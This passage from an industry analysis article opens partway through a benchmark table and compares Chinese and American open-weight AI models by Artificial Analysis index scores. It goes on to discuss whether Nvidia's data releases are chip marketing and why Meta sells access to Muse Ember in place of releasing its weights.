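| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 552 billion (16 billion) | 39 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 753 billion (40 billion) | 45 | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 594 billion (17 billion) | not listed | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 1 trillion (42 billion) | 46 | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | China | 560 billion (25 billion) | 41 | 30 |
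| Mistral Large 4 | France | 1.1 trillion (52 billion) | 38 | 26 |
| Beam 1.0 | US | 501 billion (23 billion) | not listed | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | US | 120 billion (12 billion) | 26 | 14 |
| **Muse Spark Open** | US | 816 billion (42 billion) | 39 | not listed |

On version 5.0.1, the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 15 points ahead of the best listed American one, which came from Thinking Machines. Nvidia's Super VL was 32 points behind. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's lead would have been two points. Inkling 2 Small ranked above Xiaomi's and Ant's models.

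Muse Spark Open's place is harder to judge because it isn't in the November table. The three models within two points of it in October scored between 26 and 33 in November, so it would probably have scored in that range too. This estimate is rough, partly because DeepSeek and Ant updated their models between the two sets of scores, but it suggests that Meta's model was close to Inkling 2 Small and that Meta may have lost the American lead within weeks of claiming it.

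Moonshot quickly undid Meta's progress. After it released K3.1 Pro's weights, the gap between Muse Spark Open and the best Chinese open model grew from seven points to about 16 in the October scores, assuming the two scores come from comparable versions of the index.

Release dates give a rough measure of the gap in months. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June, and below Kimi K3, which came out in mid-July. That puts the best American open model in mid-October three to four months behind Chinese labs. In November, Inkling 2 Small was still one point behind GLM-5.3, which came out in August. These estimates place progress on a single scale, but a model can be four months behind at research and level at office work.

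American closed models were well ahead of all of these. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, 12 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On version 4.3, the gap between the best closed and open models had been three points. The Chinese lead in open weights was growing on version 5, but Chinese models were also further behind the best American models than before. Part of that change came from Artificial Analysis replacing several of the tests.

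### The charge that openness is marketing for chips

The Global Times had warned in its editorial on the Poolside deal that Nvidia's openness might be an expensive cover for selling chips. Nvidia's release of most of Lightning's training data is some evidence against that, because the data is useful to people who never buy an Nvidia chip. A Chinese lab, for example, could train on the same text using Huawei's processors. A company that only wanted to sell hardware could have released only the weights, as many developers do.

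Artificial Analysis's separate Openness Index gives a model up to 18 points, six of them for its training data, and converts the total to a scale of 100. Muse Glimmer scored 44, or eight points. A model whose developer publishes no training data can score at most 67, however generous its licence.

The commercial half of the charge is largely true. Publishing data helps more people train models, which serves Jensen Huang's aim of increasing demand for chips. A commercial motive for sharing data may last longer than a patriotic one, at least while free models increase chip sales, though the Global Times treats it as a reason to doubt the openness. A better test of Nvidia's sincerity will be whether it publishes what it learns from the Model Factory, since it has paid for that work and could easily keep the results to itself.

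### Priorities and motives

Spending money and giving up revenue are more convincing than an essay because they cost a company money. Nvidia's $6 billion purchase shows that it valued better Nemotron models above anything else it could have bought with the money. The purchase doesn't establish Nvidia's motive, because it would help the company's chip business as well as help it compete with China.

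Good Chinese models already help Nvidia sell chips. In October, Artificial Analysis published its first agent-workload results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest server system, and all four models tested were Chinese (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and two from DeepSeek). That makes the Poolside deal slightly better evidence that Nvidia cares who builds the models, though the deal could also mean only that Nvidia wants models it can design around its own hardware.

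Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after launching a replacement, but it has kept back those of its newer models and sells access to them instead. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) describes a small, cheap model that Meta launched in November through its own API and its coding tool, Muse Code. Muse Ember scored 36 on version 5, higher than every downloadable model except Kimi K3.1 Pro. By publishing its weights, Meta could have taken the American lead in open models by five points.

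Meta chose to sell it instead, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. This fits the two-track strategy that Sun described, in which Meta keeps its best models for sale. It would also make sense if Meta were more worried about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Moonshot. Even releasing the weights of Muse Wonder might not have put Meta in first place. That model costs about 50 times as much per task as Muse Ember and scored 44, two points less than the model Moonshot was giving away.
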